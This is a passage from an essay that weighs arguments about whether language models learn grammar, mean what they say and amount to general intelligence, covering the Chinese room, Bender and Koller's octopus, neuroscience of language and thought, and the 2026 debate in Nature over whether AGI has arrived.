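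The evidence from humans is uncertain too. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues in which adults learnt an "impossible" version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Bolhuis and colleagues instead stress the finding, from this kind of research, that a brain network involving Broca's area responds differently to impossible rules. Perhaps the adults treated the rules as a puzzle, and children could never pick them up as a first language. Nobody can test this directly, because raising children on an impossible language would be deeply unethical, as Kallini and Potts (2025) point out in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*.

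Kallini and Potts would rather use the disagreements to improve the models. For example, many models can look back perfectly over long stretches of text, which people can't do. Limiting this memory might bias a model toward languages that keep related words close together, as human languages do. If impossible languages were then harder for the altered model to learn, that would suggest that memory limits help explain why human languages are the way they are.

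### Learning language and learning it as people do

The claim that only humans can learn a language's grammar is false whichever side is right about impossible languages. If Chomsky and his co-authors are right that models learn these languages as easily as real ones, then models have no bias towards human grammar. They have learnt English grammar anyway, so a learner with enough text doesn't need such a bias. If Chomsky and his co-authors are wrong, models do have a helpful bias, and they have it without human genes.

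A sceptic could still argue that only humans can learn a language from as few words as a child hears. This may be true of today's machines, since no model has yet done so as well as a child. But if an inborn grammar makes the difference, engineers could try to build one in. Bowers and Mitchell say that a similar attempt by Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths in 2025 didn't make models much more efficient. One disappointing attempt is a reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't show that machines can never learn a language from so few words.

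The claim that machines learn language as humans do has much less support, and the amount of data isn't the only reason. Bolhuis and colleagues note that children go through stages of using structures that the adults around them don't, and see nothing similar in models. The kind of text a model is trained on also seems to make surprisingly little difference. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same grammar score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that children may respond to things a transcript leaves out, such as whether the speaker is the person who looks after them.

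This difference matters in practice for languages with little written material. BabyBabelLM, a collection of text for training child-scale models in more than 45 languages, has only about a million words for each of the languages with the least data. Children learn the grammar of such a language by about age five, but a model trained only on those million words would still make many mistakes. Developers therefore have to find more text or rely on what a model has learnt from other languages.

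## Do language models mean what they say?

Nobody has shown whether language models mean what they say. A sceptic can accept that models converse fluently and know grammar, and still hold that they produce language without using it, because they understand and intend nothing. If the sceptic is right, there is a real difference between people and machines, but this difference supports the argument from language only if a machine has to understand or intend something to do the work of a general AI.

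A sceptical letter to the Times Literary Supplement, which Language Log's *LLMs that quack like a duck* reprinted in June 2025, compared a chatbot to a doll that says "Mama" when tilted. The writer said the only intention behind a chatbot's words comes from the person who prompts it. One reader replied that people also produce a good deal of thoughtless chatter.

Specialists disagree too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

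### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that computers understand nothing began as a response to programs that Roger Schank's team at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, such a program could answer "no", although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers claimed that the programs literally understood the stories.

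In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese, and the rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. People outside pass him a story and some questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back other symbols, without knowing that they answer the questions. Searle supposes that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

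A common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

This answer assumes that any understanding in Searle's head would have to be his own. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes an objection to that assumption by the philosopher David Cole. If people ask Searle in Chinese how tall he is and what he had for breakfast, the replies won't give his height or his breakfast. They will express the memories and opinions of a different character, and if anyone understands Chinese, it is that character. Searle's own ignorance of Chinese would then not show that there is no understanding of it in his head. Similarly, a brain can understand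 English although none of its neurons does.

Our intuitions about a job this large are also hard to trust. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one operation per second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to write a single word. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar point about someone who waves a magnet in a dark room. The person sees no light, but would be wrong to conclude that light isn't an electromagnetic wave.

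Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and motorized limbs, so that it could connect the word "hamburger" with actual hamburgers. Searle replied that, from inside the robot, he would only receive more symbols from the camera, and could move the robot's legs by following the rules without knowing it had legs. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, objected that this shows only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection to the world, and that other kinds might work.

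Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He also allowed that something made of different materials might understand if it had the brain's causal powers. So his argument, if it is correct, shows only that running a program is not enough by itself to produce understanding.

No conversation could test his claim, because he assumes from the start that the answers are perfect. A standard formula makes this plain. If $U$ is the claim that a machine understands and $E$ is some evidence, then

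$$\frac{P(U\mid E)}{P(\text{not }U\mid E)}=\frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)}\times\frac{P(E\mid U)}{P(E\mid \text{not }U)}$$

Suppose you think the odds are 1 to 9 that a machine understands Chinese. In Searle's thought experiment, the machine answers well whether or not it understands, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 however good its answers are. A theory of how brains produce understanding could change the odds, because we would then know what to look for in a computer, but nobody has such a theory yet.

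If understanding made no difference to behaviour, natural selection couldn't have favoured it, so it would be odd that people have it. Searle could answer that understanding is how brains produce the right behaviour. That is plausible, but a machine might still produce the same behaviour in another way.

### An octopus on the line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a claim that is easier to test. They argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the things people use them to communicate:

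$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of communicative intents, and $M$ contains the pairs that go together. For example, $M$ might pair "Is anyone using this?" with a request to take a chair. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Text contains only the expressions, so learning $M$ from text is like trying to reconstruct a two-column table from one column.

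They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It manages small talk well, and when A describes a catapult for coconuts, she accepts its reply of "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

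Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, and one of its suggestions was to strap the sticks to your chest and run away. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". Its answers included seven, six and ten. They said the problem was beyond any pure language model. But that same year OpenAI described GPT-3, which was also trained only to predict text and could reliably add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples. Chatbots now also give sensible advice about bears.

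Results like these should change a sceptic's mind somewhat. Suppose you expected useful advice nine times in ten from a system that understood the question, and one time in ten from a system that didn't. If you started with odds of 1 to 9 that the system understood, one useful answer would bring you to even odds. You might reasonably reply that the octopus had read only two people's messages, whereas a language model has read hiking guides. But Bender and Koller say the amount of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This repeats Descartes's mistake of assuming that a machine needs a separate arrangement for every remark.

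The octopus argument is stronger when applied to identifying objects. The octopus could read any amount about coconuts and still be unable to pick one out from a pile of fruit if it had no way to connect words with what it saw. Similarly, a model trained on text and separate, unlabelled photographs couldn't reasonably be expected to count the jumping dogs in a picture.

But developers now train leading models on images and sound as well as text, and on the results of actions, such as whether a program the model wrote runs correctly. Bender and Koller say their argument doesn't cover such training, and they accept that a system could learn meaning this way to the extent that the additional data reflects what people intend. Their argument therefore has little bearing on today's leading models, though Searle would still object that pictures reach a computer as more symbols.

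Bender is no less sceptical now. In 2021 she, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", because they string words together by probability without reference to meaning. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". The phrase fits a chatbot that invents a court case, but it describes how a model produces words, and we can't work out from that alone which tasks the model will fail.

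### Can words get their meaning from other words?

Bender and Koller's argument assumes that meaning has to connect language with something outside it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that this connection is the main part of meaning. We understand "perpetual motion machine", although none has ever existed. A postage stamp could be made of glass, too small to see or bigger than a house. It is a stamp because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. On this view, a word's meaning lies mostly in how its concept relates to others, as the concept of a stamp relates to payment, letters and delivery. People's writing reflects those relations, so a model can learn them from text.

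Colour words are a good example because understanding them seems to require sight. Piantadosi and Hill cite experiments in which models trained only on text arranged colour words in much the same pattern as the colours themselves. In related work, a model given a few examples of how words match the world could match the rest. It had apparently learned from text how the words relate to one another, so a few examples were enough to connect them to the world.

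Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that the same pattern can fit many different things. "It is cold and it is wet" is true only if both halves are true. An electrical circuit can follow the same rule, outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1, but its output isn't about anything. They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would have exactly the same weights.

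It would be hard for two such communities to write the same texts. If "hot" meant cold, people would write about hot snow and about wearing gloves in hot weather. To keep the texts the same, we would also have to swap the meanings of "snow" and "fire", then "gloves", "sweat", "January" and so on. Each additional text makes a consistent swap harder to find. Philosophers can always invent a bizarre swap that works, but they can do the same for human speech.

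A model with the right relations between its concepts should draw the right conclusions from new facts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that theories basing meaning on such relations traditionally require sensitivity to these inferences, as well as similarity between words. An easy test is to tell a model that an imaginary country charges for letters on delivery, then ask what its people would do with their unused stamps. A model that had learnt only which words appear near "stamp" would often answer wrongly.

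Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, goes further and calls the demand for grounding "misguided". He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write. On this definition, a system that has mastered the relations within that text has mastered language, whether or not it understands as people do. This settles the matter by definition, which is no more convincing than defining language as something only conscious beings can have. Mańczak also thought that some words must have self-evident meanings, because definitions would otherwise be circular. Borchmann doesn't explain where a text-only model would get those meanings.

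### Borrowing a name

Even if words must connect with the world, speakers may not have to make the connection themselves. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They also imagine that Luke, a student who has just read this claim in a very short article, texts you the same sentence. The claim is false, because the logician Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke has still said something about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing.

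Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is wrong. Luke's word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he learned it from people whose use of the name traces back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can point at an elm and say, falsely, that it is a beech, because their word "beech" still refers to beeches. The words in a language model's training text have the same kind of history. If that history is enough for Luke's word to refer, then being shut off from the world doesn't prevent a model's words from referring to things.

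Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, and whether it can have even the slight, unspoken intention to use words as others do.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model can't mean what it says. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke's remark that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would no longer be referring to the emperor. In another of their examples, a woman called Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would say that her remark was false, even though everyone else could see the cricket bat and thought she meant that. What she meant depended on what she had in mind.

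According to the argument, a speaker needs only an unspoken intention, not a conscious one, to mean what they say. This intention consists of internal states that correspond to the things the speaker is talking about and explain what the speaker says. This definition is useful because researchers can look for such states.

They think models lack them partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. That is true only at the first step. As Borchmann notes, modern models then adjust each word's numbers to fit its context, so "bat" has different numbers after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket.

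Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model asked for directions from Jackson Heights to New York University has no memories of either place to consult. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined a similar case by asking the model Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Inside the model they found activity that represented Texas, which the prompt hadn't mentioned, and this activity helped to produce the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In another experiment, the model wrote a rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit", and it had represented that word as a possible rhyme before it began the line.

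These internal states corresponded to something the model was writing about, and they changed what it wrote. That is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask for, and the rhyme looks like a simple kind of intention. They could still reply that the activity stands for patterns in writing about Texas rather than for Texas itself. Cases where what people usually write doesn't match the world would help decide this. For example, researchers could show a three-legged dog to a model with a camera and ask how many legs the dog has. A system guided mainly by what people write about dogs would tend to say four.

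### Speaking as acting

Speaking is a form of action that can commit the speaker to something. If you promise to return a book, you are at fault for keeping it. If you assert that a bridge is safe, other people can demand your reasons and blame you if it collapses. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores treated this kind of commitment as central to language. They held that a computer can't commit itself to anything, though it can convey the commitments of the people who design it.

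Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, add that speakers have bodies, take part in shared activities and always have something to lose. ChatGPT risks nothing when it produces a sentence and feels no guilt if the sentence is false. Their main example is "algospeak", the substitute words people use on social media to get past automatic filters, such as "unalive" for "dead". People invent these words because they badly want to keep talking about a subject. Birhane and McGann doubt that a language model would do so unprompted, because it has nothing it needs to say.

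Some of their points are about behaviour. They cite a finding that people ask for clarification about every 84 seconds in ordinary conversation, and suggest that chatbots rarely do. The criticism is fair and fits the evidence that models guess too early what a user wants. But developers can reward a model for asking questions, so this fault needn't be permanent.

Their central claim is that fluent output can never be evidence of linguistic agency, which can only be shown in dealings where something matters to those involved. They accept that engineers might one day build an artificial agent of this kind. A plausible candidate would be a robot that had to keep itself running, depended on other agents to do so, and lost their help if it broke its word.

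Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI can assert anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it can't, because in their view its sentences express nothing that could be true or false. Someone who rejects that view might still doubt that a chatbot asserts things, on the grounds that nobody can hold it to what it says.

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline then refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. The chatbot's answer committed the airline, as a ticket clerk's would have.

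Being answerable for what one says depends partly on other people's rules. A parliament could make chatbots liable for their statements, with any damages paid from a fund in each chatbot's name. This would make the chatbots legally answerable without making them any better at translating or reasoning.

### Meaning and getting things done

If we define language use as requiring consciousness or responsibility, it may be true that no machine uses language, but we can no longer use that claim to predict what work machines can't do.

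The sceptics' own examples imply that a system can use language well without understanding it. If Searle is right, his room gives perfect answers and understands nothing. Bender and Koller conclude that if a system trained separately on texts in two languages learnt to translate accurately between them, then accurate translation wouldn't require understanding, whereas Bar-Hillel thought in 1960 that it did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people gain knowledge from chatbots. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot mentions bats, you will take it to mean the animal and learn something true, even if the chatbot meant nothing.

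To rule out general AI, a sceptic has to name a task that requires meaning something or wanting something. Bender and Koller chose helping someone fend off a bear as a task that requires meaning something, and Landgrebe and Smith chose conversation as one that requires wanting something.

Whether a machine means what it says can still matter a great deal for other reasons. Someone who receives an apology usually wants whoever is apologizing to be sorry, so a well-worded apology from a machine that regrets nothing may be worthless to them. It matters less whether a machine means the words of a contract it writes, because the commitment comes from the people who sign it.

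## Does mastering language bring general intelligence?

Mastering language doesn't by itself make a machine generally intelligent. But people write about nearly everything they know, so a machine that learns to predict their writing can learn much more than language from it.

Sceptics used to connect language and intelligence more tightly. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith argued that general AI was impossible because no machine would ever manage fluent dialogue. Now that machines do manage it, at least in short text conversations, many sceptics say that fluency isn't intelligence. The best-known recent example is Benjamin Riley's essay *Large language mistake*, published in The Verge in November 2025. The older and newer sceptics are mostly different people, and their arguments rest on different assumptions.

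### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome can't happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the outcome. A ticket is necessary for seeing a play, but it isn't sufficient, because the show might be cancelled.

The argument from language works only if language is necessary for general AI. Otherwise a machine could be generally intelligent without it, even if only humans can use language. Anyone who thinks a fluent chatbot must be generally intelligent is assuming that language is sufficient for general intelligence.

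Riley denies that mastering language is sufficient for general intelligence. But that alone doesn't show that language models can't become generally intelligent. A ticket isn't sufficient for seeing a play either, yet people with tickets do see plays. Riley also has to show that learning from language can't supply whatever else general intelligence needs.

### Thinking without language

His evidence comes mainly from neuroscience. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review two decades of research and conclude that, in people, language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought.

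Some of the evidence comes from functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Researchers first locate a volunteer's language areas by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during something similar but meaningless, such as "o stowlaf". They then give the volunteer sums, logic problems or computer code. The language areas stay largely inactive, and the volunteer uses other parts of the brain instead. People use one network for difficult problems of many kinds and another to work out what others are thinking.

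Brain damage provides more direct evidence. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke, can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and work out what someone else believes. Researchers checked that these patients had lost words and grammar, not just the ability to pronounce words. Other people speak normally after brain damage but have trouble reasoning. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation.

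Lupyan and colleagues cite studies of aphasia that suggest some non-verbal thinking does depend on language. In one, people with aphasia did worse on non-verbal reasoning. In another, they had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that damage to the language areas often extends to neighbouring areas that do other things.

The patients who reason well are better evidence than a poor average, which could have several causes. One person who can do algebra without grammar is enough to show that an adult doesn't need grammar to do algebra. But that person learnt algebra before the stroke, presumably from a teacher who talked, so the case doesn't show whether anyone could have learnt it without language. That question is closer to what we want to know about training a machine.

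Deaf children who grow up with little or no language provide better evidence about whether learning requires language. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, these children can still learn mathematics and reason about chains of causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late.

This is a problem for the argument from language. If people can think without language, perhaps machines can too. General AI would then need language only because so much of people's work is reading, writing and talking.

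### Good grammar and little sense

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald, Blank and colleagues make a similar distinction for machines. Formal linguistic competence is the ability to get the form of language right, including its grammar and which words can go where. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

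GPT-2 was much better at grammar than at making sense. Given the prompt "The meaning of life is", it wrote that the answer was something simple that had nothing to do with who we are. It added that people are "just machines" and that being with them depends on "those characteristics", although it hadn't mentioned any. The grammar is fine, but it's hard to say what the passage means. This is a little like the reverse of aphasia, which can damage a person's language while leaving their reasoning largely intact.

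Mahowald and colleagues warn against inferring that a machine must think well because it writes well, or that it must be bad at language because it reasons badly. In the April 2024 version of their paper, they judged that the best models had a nearly human command of the form of English but still used it unevenly. GPT-4, for example, could do arithmetic with small numbers but not large ones.

Riley relies on much the same neuroscience as Mahowald and colleagues, but they don't draw his conclusion. They say they aren't arguing that functional competence is out of reach for language-based models, and they think a model trained only on language could, in principle, acquire much of it.

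### From brains to trained networks

Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, thinks that language models are "simply tools that emulate the communicative function of language", and that thinking is separate. Landymore's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says* quotes this from Riley's essay. Riley seems to reason that because one part of the brain handles language and other parts handle thought, a language model can capture only what the language part does.

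But people use more than their language areas when they write. When a mathematician writes out a proof, other areas handle the logical reasoning and the language areas help put it into words, so the text contains the results of both. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a blog post replying to Riley, makes this point by saying that neural separability doesn't imply informational separability.

The training penalty shows why this matters. Suppose a text contains "37 × 43 = 1591", and treat each number as one word. A model that had learnt only what sums look like might expect a four-digit number after the equals sign. There are 9,000 of those, so if it spread its probability evenly its penalty would be

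$$-\ln\frac{1}{9000}\approx 9.1$$

A model that could multiply might give 1591 a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of about 0.11. Training therefore favours the ability to multiply, although the model's only task is to predict text.

A model can have an incentive to learn a skill and still fail to learn it. Sums also make up a tiny share of what people write, so a model early in training gains far more from learning to make verbs agree with their subjects. That may be partly why models mastered grammar years before they could do arithmetic reliably.

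Do models divide the work as brains do? Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested five models on five formal tasks and five functional ones. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small part of the model that can do the task when the rest is disabled. They then measured how much any two circuits, $A$ and $B$, had in common:

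$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The numerator is the number of connections that appear in both circuits, and the denominator is the number that appear in at least one. Two circuits with 100 connections each that share 20 would have an overlap of 20/180, or about 0.11.

Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks. But the formal circuits also overlapped little with each other, so the models had nothing like the brain's single language network. The researchers then tried using one task's circuit to do another task. Circuits did better on other tasks of their own type, formal or functional, than on tasks of the other type, so they were partly specialised by type.

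Neither result does much to support Riley's argument. If models, unlike brains, don't have separate machinery for language and functional tasks, the brain is a poor guide to their limits. If they do, training on text has produced that separate machinery, which he thinks it can't do.

Riley also says that people who lose language can still think and fall in love, but that taking language away from a language model leaves "literally nothing at all". *The Larger Language Mistake* replies that a brain without neural activity has nothing left either. A closer comparison might be a person who had never had any senses, since a text-only model receives only text. Such a person might have very little to think about, but that wouldn't show that seeing and hearing can't teach people to think.

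He also argues from originality, saying that scientific revolutions begin with dissatisfaction with existing ideas and that a model can't be dissatisfied with its training data. That may be true, but very few people have started a scientific revolution, and a general AI only has to do what people generally can.

Riley replied to his critics that more linguistic data won't be enough to deliver "omniscient robots". He is surely right, but general intelligence doesn't require omniscience.

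### What text leaves out

A better argument against learning from language alone is that putting knowledge into words loses a lot of it, which doesn't depend on how brains are organised. The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument in *AI and the limits of language* in 2022. A musical score leaves out details that a recording captures, and neither gives you the skill to play the piece. Browning and LeCun add that words are bad at describing irregular shapes, brushwork or the movements needed to surf a wave.

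They think people can communicate through such a narrow channel because people already understand the world. Their example is Bar-Hillel's box in the pen. A machine trained only on language lacks this background, so its understanding is shallow, like that of a student who repeats a professor's jargon. They conclude that such a machine "will never approximate human intelligence", no matter how long it trains.

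Riley similarly appeals to what Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people have but can't explain, such as how to ride a bicycle.

Text certainly leaves things out, but it is unclear how many of them a general AI would need. Drafting a contract doesn't require knowing how to surf. A set designer, however, has to judge whether a staircase will look cramped from the balcony, and reading about staircases may not be enough to learn this.

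Some of the evidence for shallow understanding is out of date. Browning and LeCun said that models could explain long division but not do it, and that they could remember only about a paragraph of text. Those were limits of 2022 models. Models can now take in whole novels, although they still receive them as words.

Language is also a narrow channel only in that each sentence carries little information, and trillions of words can carry a great deal. People who were born blind know a lot about how things look, much of it from what others have told them. Lupyan and colleagues recommend a review that draws parallels between blind people's knowledge and that of language models. But no amount of general reading can supply the state of a particular room at a particular moment, so someone has to look, or describe the room to the machine.

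LeCun objects to relying on language alone. According to Landymore, he wants to build systems that learn how the three-dimensional world works from physical data as well as language. He disagrees with the leading companies about how to reach general intelligence, but he isn't arguing that machines can't have it.

### What language carries

Lupyan and colleagues think language contributes much more to intelligence than these critics allow. Their main reason is that many people develop a vocabulary over many generations. Nearly every child who hears number words learns to count, though hardly anyone could invent those words. Deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up without number words have trouble representing exact quantities, even though they live among people who use numbers every day.

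A language contains thousands of these ready-made concepts, so a network that learns to predict what people say also learns how people divide up the world, and something about cause and effect. On this view, a language model becomes more capable by learning language and doesn't have to be intelligent first. Lupyan and colleagues note that models also pick up abilities that researchers had thought were necessary for learning language, such as working out what a speaker is hinting at.

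Some of their evidence comes from people:

- **Deaf children without a conventional sign language** struggle with some kinds of spatial reasoning and with working out what other people believe.
- **Named categories** are easier to learn than unnamed ones, even when people's other experience is the same.
- **Verbal interference**, such as having to repeat words during a task, makes people worse at learning rules and at attending to one feature of an object.

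Adults with aphasia usually do well at working out what others believe. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that adults can use this ability without language, but that children need language to develop it, because people mostly find out what others think by being told. This fits both sets of findings and would also explain why language looks so separate from thought in brain scans of adults.

Fedorenko and colleagues aren't persuaded. They say the evidence about development is disputed, and that language areas are already distinct from reasoning areas in young children. They also point out that helpful symbols needn't be words. The numeral "9" works as well as the word "nine", and doing sums with numerals doesn't activate the language areas.

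Much of this dispute doesn't matter for machines. Both groups agree that language passes on knowledge extremely well, and Fedorenko and colleagues doubt that our species could have been so successful without it. People can learn chemistry from books, and a network might likewise learn to reason from text if the text carries enough of what people have worked out, whether or not people reason in words.

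A follower of Chomsky might reject the idea that language is mainly for communication, as Jeffrey Watumull does. Watumull, who wrote the 2023 New York Times essay with Chomsky and Ian Roberts, argues in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* that language "creates thoughts" and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. If he is right, a machine that really had language would be well on the way to thinking. A sceptic who agrees with him therefore can't say both that models have mastered language and that language has nothing to do with thought.

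Lupyan and colleagues also predict that networks trained without any language will be capable of the kinds of intelligence that other animals have. But they expect these networks to struggle with analogies, with a sophisticated grasp of other minds, and with learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival.

One could test this prediction by training two networks of the same size on the same videos, one with speech and subtitles and the other without, then giving both puzzles that contain no words. If the network trained without speech and subtitles did just as well, the prediction would be wrong. The experiment would be hard to control, because videos of people are full of things that language made possible, such as a shopkeeper counting out change.

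### Has general AI already arrived?

Four academics at the University of California San Diego think that current language models already have general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, made the case in Nature that February. (One of the four, the linguist Leon Bergen, isn't the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.)

They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, explains that they look for breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. They don't require a machine to be perfect, since no person is, or to know every subject or think as people do.

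They also sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, including passing the Turing test. The next is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. They say the best models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

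Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, lists several objections, including that models understand only words. A related objection is that models have no inner picture of the physical world. One reply is that a system has such a picture if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A text-only model could pass that test, for instance by working out whether the audience would still see an actor come down the stairs if the staircase faced the wings. Leading models now take in images as well, so the objection that they understand only words is out of date in its simplest form.

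They respond to the objection that intelligence needs a body by arguing that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. They also point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner, commenting on the post, objected that Hawking did have a body. Hawking had walked and used his hands for years before he fell ill. His case, like that of the patient who can do algebra after a stroke, shows that people can keep an ability after losing something that may have helped them develop it. The alien is a better example than Hawking, but it is imaginary.

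Another commenter, Daniel Story, argued that if general intelligence means doing the cognitive tasks that humans do, and controlling one's movements is one of them, then requiring a body isn't mere bias. That seems right, but it applies to a broader definition than the usual one, which concerns intellectual work.

### The replies

In *AI and the human mind*, one of several responses published in Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects that we don't fully know how minds produce intelligent behaviour, whereas we do know that models work by predicting tokens. He thinks this explains what models do without supposing they are intelligent. He allows that general AI is possible in principle, but would want evidence of behaviour that a machine's known mechanism can't fully explain.

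It's hard to see how any machine could provide such evidence, since every working machine does what its mechanism makes it do. If neuroscientists explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons, Vannacci's standard would also seem to imply that we no longer had reason to call people intelligent. He could answer that our concept of intelligence comes from people, but then he would just be holding machines to a stricter standard. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't tell us how it reaches a correct answer to a new problem.

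The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a subtler version in a comment on the Daily Nous post. A quick look is usually enough to tell that something in a grocery shop is fruit. But it would no longer be enough if we knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit. Similarly, good answers are weaker evidence of intelligence when engineers built the system to give good answers.

He is right that this should make us more careful, and the way to check a machine we doubt is to give it harder and less familiar work. The results may never settle whether the machine thinks as we do, but general AI, as most people define it, requires only that the machine can do the work.

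In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant robust ability in unfamiliar situations, whereas benchmarks are controlled tests that companies can train for. They cite an experiment in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models tended to answer confidently anyway.

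This is the best of the replies. Two good judges can reason differently, but a verdict is worse if it is confident despite poor evidence. Anyone who relies on a machine also needs to know when to doubt it.

Their other evidence has held up less well. They wrote that models struggle with long tasks, and that the open mathematical problems models had solved were sometimes obscure ones that known techniques could solve. Since then, models have helped prove well-known conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often finish software projects that would take a person a day.

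Part of the disagreement is about words. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes Chen and his co-authors for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". An accountant who can't cook, code or speak Finnish has general intelligence, but a machine with exactly her abilities would fall far short of AGI if AGI means the ability to do the whole range of work that different people do. The Nature article makes a good case that models meet the standard we apply to one person, but it takes more to show that they could do most people's jobs.

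### What further training adds

The models in this dispute have learnt from more than ordinary text. Mahowald and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers no longer relied mainly on training models to predict more text. They also trained models on particular kinds of task, rewarded answers that people liked, and connected models to calculators and other programs.

A familiar puzzle shows why prediction alone isn't enough to get correct answers. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Suppose that 60 per cent of the answers people had written down were 10p. A perfect predictor of text would then give 10p a probability of 0.6, because its task is to predict what people write. If developers instead reward the model for the correct answer, training shifts the probability towards 5p.

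Training can't reward a correct answer that the model never produces, so the model needs some ability to begin with. Lupyan and colleagues say models need relatively little training on examples of tasks, but this training works only if the base model has already learnt enough from predicting text. They also note that models do better on many tasks when they write out their reasoning before answering, which requires no new information about the world.

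Tools can do part of a task for a language model, while images can give it information that text doesn't. A model with a calculator doesn't have to multiply large numbers itself, but it still has to identify which numbers to multiply. A photograph can show how steep a particular staircase is, which the set designer's language model could not have learned from any book.

If Riley means that predicting more and more text won't be enough for general AI, he may well be right, and developers have been acting as though he is. But that argument covers only one stage of training, so it doesn't show what a system can do after the other stages.

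## Will other human abilities take machines much longer?

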